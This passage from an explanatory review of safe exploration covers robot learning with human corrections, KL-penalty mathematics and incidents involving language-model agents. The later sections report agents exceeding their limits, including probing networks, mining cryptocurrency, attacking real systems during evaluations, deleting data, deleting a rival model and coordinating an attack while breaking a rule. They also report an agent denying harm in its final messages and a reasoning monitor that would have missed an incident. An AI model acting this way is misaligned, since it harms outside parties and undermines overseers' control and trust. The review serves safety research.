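| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
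| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The HIL-SERL robots were also 1.8 times as fast as the imitators on average. A robot that succeeds in all 100 of its trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but on most of these tasks the advantage over imitation is much too large to be luck.

Corrections mattered most where the robot could not find the solution alone. When it had ten times as many demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, but still reached 100% for a third task, flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

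Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long corrections to guide the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. The learner then overestimates how good its situation was before the person stepped in, and training can become unstable. The researchers found that robots improved faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let them explore.

### Corrections for a robot that already has experience

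Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, apply corrections to a much larger system from the company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before practising any of the tasks below, it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

The robot then attempts each task, and people label every attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Actions that bring the robot sufficiently closer get a positive label, as do all human corrections, and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels, then runs with the label set to positive so that it favours the better actions.

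| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Over 90% success, and about 50% more items per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | About half as many failures, and more than twice the output per hour |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Over 90% success, and more than twice the output per hour |
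| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and labelling, and twice the output per hour |

The paper's appendix calls the 600 box attempts demonstrations, while its main text calls them autonomous trials. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours without a break and used the box robot in a factory. Most of the remaining box-assembly failures were timeouts, which are far milder than crashes.

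Later systems still depend on people. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) begins each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person continues to correct the robot as it practises. One system described in *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) brings in human help based on how uncertain the robot's policy is, much as the agents in the proofs ask an adviser about unfamiliar situations. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Physical Intelligence's method to humanoid robots in shops. It also treats every correction as a good example, which works only if the people correcting the robot seldom make mistakes.

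### How much exploration people prevented

Neither set of trials counted the harmful moves that people stopped. Luo and colleagues report the share of time the operator was in control, which fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks they plotted. Amin and colleagues report the share of attempts that included corrections, about half for espresso and 39% for varied laundry. A takeover might have prevented a spill or only freed a stuck arm. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, Saunders and colleagues could count blocked catastrophes because they had defined beforehand what a catastrophe was.

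People probably prevented most of the dangerous exploration before practice began. The laundry robot improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without any corrections, but it had already learned to fold them well from demonstrations. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy: it mostly did what already seemed best and found new solutions through small random variations and human corrections. A robot like this rarely tries anything wild, so a supervisor rarely needs to stop it.

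Corrections also have limits as a safeguard. Luo and colleagues did not use them when a robot learned to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because they judged live feedback impractical for that task. Amin and colleagues found the T-shirt robot hard to correct once it was nearly as fast as the people who had trained it.

### Safeguards outside the learning algorithm

Some of the safety in these trials came from the equipment. For tasks involving contact, a low-level controller limited how hard HIL-SERL's arms could push. Luo and colleagues wanted this controller to be safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions. The memory cards and drives survived training, and the assembled computer started up, but this is weak evidence that the learner itself was careful. On the drone, SafeOpt tuned control in one direction while separate controllers kept the other two directions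 and the heading stable.

The machines were also small or worked where people could step in, and most mistakes did little harm. A remote-controlled car that hits a tyre can usually drive again, and spilled coffee takes a few minutes to clean up. The same error rates would be unacceptable in a full-sized car or an operating theatre.

All the learners also relied on resets between attempts. People or scripted movements put the parts back, and the race cars began each episode from a new starting position. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without such resets as an open problem.

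To separate the algorithm's contribution from the equipment's, researchers would have to keep the equipment the same, remove the algorithm's caution and measure the harm. The race car comparison between five models and their average did this on a small scale. The robot arm comparison without corrections measured how often the robot succeeded, not how much damage it caused.

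## Reports from the training and use of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model has already been trained on much of what people have written down, whereas the race cars began with a mediocre driving policy and the robot arms with demonstrations of their tasks. The agent can mistakenly delete other people's files or spend their money, often while nobody is watching.

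### Knowledge acquired before the first trial

A language model first learns to predict text. Given part of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training then raises the probability of the word that came next. For example, if "Never eat a wild mushroom unless you are" is followed by "certain", a model that gave "certain" a probability of 5% might give it 6% after the update. To predict well across billions of passages, the model has to learn much of what the writers knew, including which mushrooms are deadly. It learns this without taking any actions that could hurt someone.

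Developers then train the model on demonstrations of the behaviour they want. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, class this step as imitation learning. Training by trial and error usually comes last, and their survey lists safe exploration at that stage as an open problem.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes this sequence for ROME, a coding agent. Its developers trained an existing language model on about 500 billion more word fragments of code and reasoning, then on about 300 billion from task attempts recorded by stronger models, and then on roughly a million selected demonstrations. ROME practised by trial and error only after these stages, on about 2,000 tasks.

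The parents in Lindström and colleagues' simulation could not warn their offspring from their own experience that an option was deadly. Text is a better source in this respect because it preserves what witnesses saw, so a model can learn from accident reports about people who left no other record of their mistake.

The comparison with social transmission is weaker for behaviour. Offspring in that simulation inherited one surviving parent's habits, whereas a model that predicts text has to predict reckless people as well as careful ones, so it can identify an action as dangerous without being inclined to avoid it. Few of the people who wrote the text could run hundreds of commands an hour on a stranger's server, and their habits may not suit an agent that can. Unlike foragers in a village, who differ in what they know, copies of one model all have the same gaps, so a mistake by one is likely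 to recur in the others.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found such a gap between knowledge and behaviour. All 19 openly available models tested usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. When a user asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, although any of the models could probably have explained why a nurse shouldn't do that.

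### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Trial and error can pull a model away from what it learned from people if other behaviour earns more reward. Developers often counter this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's new action probabilities are from its starting ones. The divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its starting probability. The learner maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

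At the best compromise, the reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to starting probability is the same for every action. Otherwise, the learner could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Each action's new probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Lim and colleagues' safe-support Q-learning uses the same formula, with a safe policy as the starting point.

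Suppose an action starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 10 points more than anything else the model might do. When β is 1, the action's weight rises by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and its new probability is about 2%. When β is 0.5, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the model takes the action 99.8% of the time. When β is 2, the model takes the action about once in 6,700 tries.

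The penalty for always taking the action explains the sudden change. It equals β times the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8. When β is 1, the penalty is 13.8 points, more than the 10-point reward. When β is 0.5, it is only 6.9 points. The penalty therefore discourages unlikely actions but rules out only those with a starting probability of exactly zero, and a language model gives almost every action a probability above zero.

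The penalty also measures how unusual an action is, not how much harm it does. An odd turn of phrase and the deletion of a database receive the same penalty if they are equally unlikely under the starting model. β can only be interpreted relative to the size of the rewards. When β is 0.1, the usual default in the training method Plaut used, a reward advantage of 1 has the same effect as an advantage of 10 when β is 1.

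### Situations without precedent

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this safeguard can fail even when the starting model imitates a careful person extremely well. Their argument concerns events that have never happened before.

After such an event, a good predictor cannot determine whether the person would carry on as usual or switch to some other simple rule, so it gives every simple rule some probability. One of these rules is to do whatever earns the most reward. Suppose the predictor gives that rule a probability of one in a million. If the agent starts to follow it, the predictor soon predicts more of the same behaviour, so the agent incurs the penalty of about 13.8 points (with β at 1) roughly once, not at every step. If the new behaviour earns an extra 0.1 points per step, the extra reward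 offsets the penalty after about 138 steps.

The agent can also cause the unprecedented event itself, and almost any trivial novelty is enough. The imitator can never rule out that the person would behave differently from now on, just as the agents in the proof about asymptotic optimality could never rule out that one more white mushroom would bring heaven.

Cohen and his co-authors proved this for an idealised predictor and wrote that the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure. As a remedy, they proposed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do, much like the agents in the proofs about advisers. A real language model may give strange continuations more or less probability than the ideal predictor would, so the theorem doesn't show how large the risk is in practice.

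### Unrequested actions during training

Developers let agents practise in sandboxes, which are isolated, disposable computing environments. A sandbox provides the resets that many proofs assume, but a reset restores only what is inside the sandbox.

Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers ROME's developers were using to train it. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and the developers matched them to episodes in which ROME was running code. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had probed the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of ROME's tasks or necessary to complete them.

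Afterwards, the developers collected and wrote scenarios about security, obeying limits and honest reporting, and built a system that planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks. They then produced examples of agents completing these tasks safely, for use in later training. They attribute the episodes to reward-driven optimisation but do not say how often the behaviour occurred. An action with a one-in-a-million probability will happen about once in a million attempts, so chance alone would produce some rare actions at this scale, but the recurrence over several runs suggests something more systematic.

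Much of the damage that the Chinese company DeepSeek saw in its sandboxes came from ordinary commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched every file it could reach, which triggered a bug and crashed the core of the operating system. Another crashed its own system by running attack commands inside its own container instead of against the separate practice target they were meant for. A third started a command that never stops printing, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output.

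Other agents looked for answers to their tasks in system logs and internal communication channels. After the engineers restricted access to these, one agent tried to get at protected content, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. The damage to this shared equipment was a side effect of the agent's search for an answer.

DeepSeek's engineers now limit which files and internal channels an agent can use, and they give each task a list of the outside services it may contact. Huang and colleagues say these controls are only a partial solution and do not protect against commands that trigger bugs in the operating system. Up to 3,200 containers can share one machine's operating-system core, so one agent's mistake can end many other agents' work. One group of about 160 machines runs some three million sandboxes a day. If one in a million caused serious damage, there would be about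 three incidents a day, but the engineers do not report the actual rate.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, tried to provoke harmful behaviour during training instead of waiting for it. They trained eight small or medium-sized models on ordinary programming problems and added background information that might lead a model to do harm. In one case, the background was that another team's new model would make a developer's work worthless. A model solved the problem as asked but slipped in a command to delete the rival model.

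The researchers wrote 108 such backgrounds. A third contained explicit instructions to do harm, a third contained hints, and a third gave only information. When given only information, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of training runs. The other seven models did so in 3% to 29% of runs. The two lowest rates, 3.3% and 5.8%, came from models that reason at length before answering.

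These percentages exaggerate how often the models misbehave, because a training run counts as harmful if it contains a single harmful program. If each program had a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a run of 1,000 programs would count as harmful 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also designed the backgrounds to make harmful behaviour more likely. In a further test, they put the background information into a model's earlier training instead of its instructions, and it could still lead to harmful behaviour during later practice. Knowledge inherited from text can therefore steer a model's exploration in a harmful direction, much as the misleading theories about the wheel steered people's experiments.

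### Acting on real systems described as simulated

An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation misjudges which of its errors are reversible. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

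All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The instructions, which were in effect the model's adviser, were wrong about the most important fact. They stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the test environment. They also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

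In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The repository removed the package within an hour.

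The model had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When the investigators showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgment in its written reasoning only 1% of the time. It usually treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and it described the security companies' scanners as a realistic touch.

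The investigators also replayed the run and stopped it at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of replies. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence had grown stronger.

At one decision point, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

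When pressed, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was continuing. Even if the model sincerely believed the 5% estimate, it would be a poor reason to proceed. An agent that goes ahead in 20 separate exercises, each with a 5% chance that the target is real, has a 64% chance of attacking a real system at least once.

The other models made different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded it was a complete copy. Originally, the model stopped when it found out that the internet was real, but in most replays it carried on.

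Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment instead attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says the company should have relied less on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic has since isolated its test environments better, added monitoring, set requirements for outside partners and added tests for these behaviours. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

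One of the new monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

### Whether learned restraint lasts

Saunders and colleagues' Pong programs gradually stopped avoiding the bottom of the screen once they no longer went there. Studies of chatbots had also found that a little further training can undo a model's refusal of harmful requests. Plaut tested whether the same happens to agents, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

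Four models received safety training, then helpfulness training. On average, they kept 84% of their safety gain after the second stage, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. The gain is measured against a version of the model that received only helpfulness training. For example, if a model scored 1.4 on safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.4 after safety training alone, and 2.24 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, it would have kept 0.84 of the 1-point gain.

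A safety-trained model that received the request about the diabetes drug asked the user to confirm the dose instead of guessing. Across all versions, however, safer models were generally less helpful, and none learned the best approach, which was to look up the missing information and then act. When Plaut reversed the order of training, the gain in helpfulness almost entirely disappeared.

The experiment covers one set of tasks, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut also could not rule out that the second stage was ineffective, in which case the safety gain would have persisted because little had worked against it.

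Models that remain restrained after further training can still choose harmful actions when earlier actions were harmful. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place, and had them choose among two safe and two harmful next steps. In one scenario, a student had joined a group sharing a stolen exam, paid for the exam and used it to study.

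With neutral instructions, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose none of the harmful steps. When the instructions also told them to stay consistent with the earlier actions, they chose harmful steps 91% to 98% of the time. Smaller models from the same two companies mostly avoided harmful steps even with this instruction. The instruction had little effect by itself, since after three safe actions no model chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time. Some other models chose harmful steps even under neutral instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios, though this fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders.

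The strongest models copied bad examples only when instructed to, and Rodríguez Salgado had switched off their step-by-step reasoning where possible. Anthropic's replays suggest that a model's own earlier actions can influence it similarly without any instruction. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since.

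### Harm that agents learn from one another

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) describes an incident in which social transmission made exploration more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes. Some had tasks they could not complete. One agent set up a message board and asked for help, and about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

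The researchers rebuilt only the first step, with 70 agents on an isolated network. Half of them lacked a key they needed. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents asked for help on it. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of 70 agents asked for help on the board, although it was still running. In another version, 39 of 50 agents messaged other agents despite a rule against it. The foragers in the earlier simulations benefited from seeing one another's discoveries, but they were not trying to get around a limit set for good reason.

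### Asking before acting

Wang and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on confirmation. They collected 253 incident reports and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as harmless offline tests. Each test usually had two versions that differed only in the hazard the report had blamed. In 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Running the program's tests wipes the live data in the rebuilt version and a temporary copy in the control version.

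Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. When a simulated user had to approve actions, none of the models caused harm in its 27 sessions, though the true rate for any single model could still be as high as about 10%.

GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of tasks when it had to ask for confirmation, completing 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The simulated user was an ideal adviser because it approved only what the task required, however often it was asked. A real user who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may not read the next one.

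Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is less reliable. In a reconstruction of the Replit incident, a rule told two commercial coding products to be careful, and they asked for permission even though the researchers had switched off their approval prompts. In another test, the same products didn't notice that apparent copies of files were only empty placeholders, a hazard no rule mentioned, and they deleted the originals in every session. Infants who have just learned to walk similarly fail to notice the hazard at the edge of a drop.

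A timely warning helped more than a general rule. In the tests that each model failed most often, the researchers added a note after every tool's output. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would erase the live database, reduced the rate of harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. The rate was 58% to 82% with a note that gave only the fact, and 83% to 98% with an irrelevant note of the same length. The models evidently knew enough to act on the warning but had not applied that knowledge unprompted. However, someone must already know about the hazard to write such a note.

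### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports contain only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. Where the reports come from also affects which dangers seem important. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker, but 62 of the 72 incidents that harmed people in ordinary use did not.

The details in these reports are often unreliable. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records after checking better sources. Reports seldom include the model's exact version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. An agent's own account is a poor substitute. After causing harm, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 final messages.

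Companies have reasons to stay silent about failures, and they choose how to describe the ones they disclose. Research papers have a similar bias. Verma (2026) remarks in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that published training runs are the small fraction that worked.

The catalogue contains 63 suitable incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, but people also used far more agents in 2026. Without a count of uneventful runs, nobody can tell whether individual agents have become more or less dangerous.

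Anthropic's figures are a partial exception, and they show how much the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet during a security exercise, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Including the fourth incident, that is seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the larger search included far more runs in which the model had little or no opportunity to do such harm.
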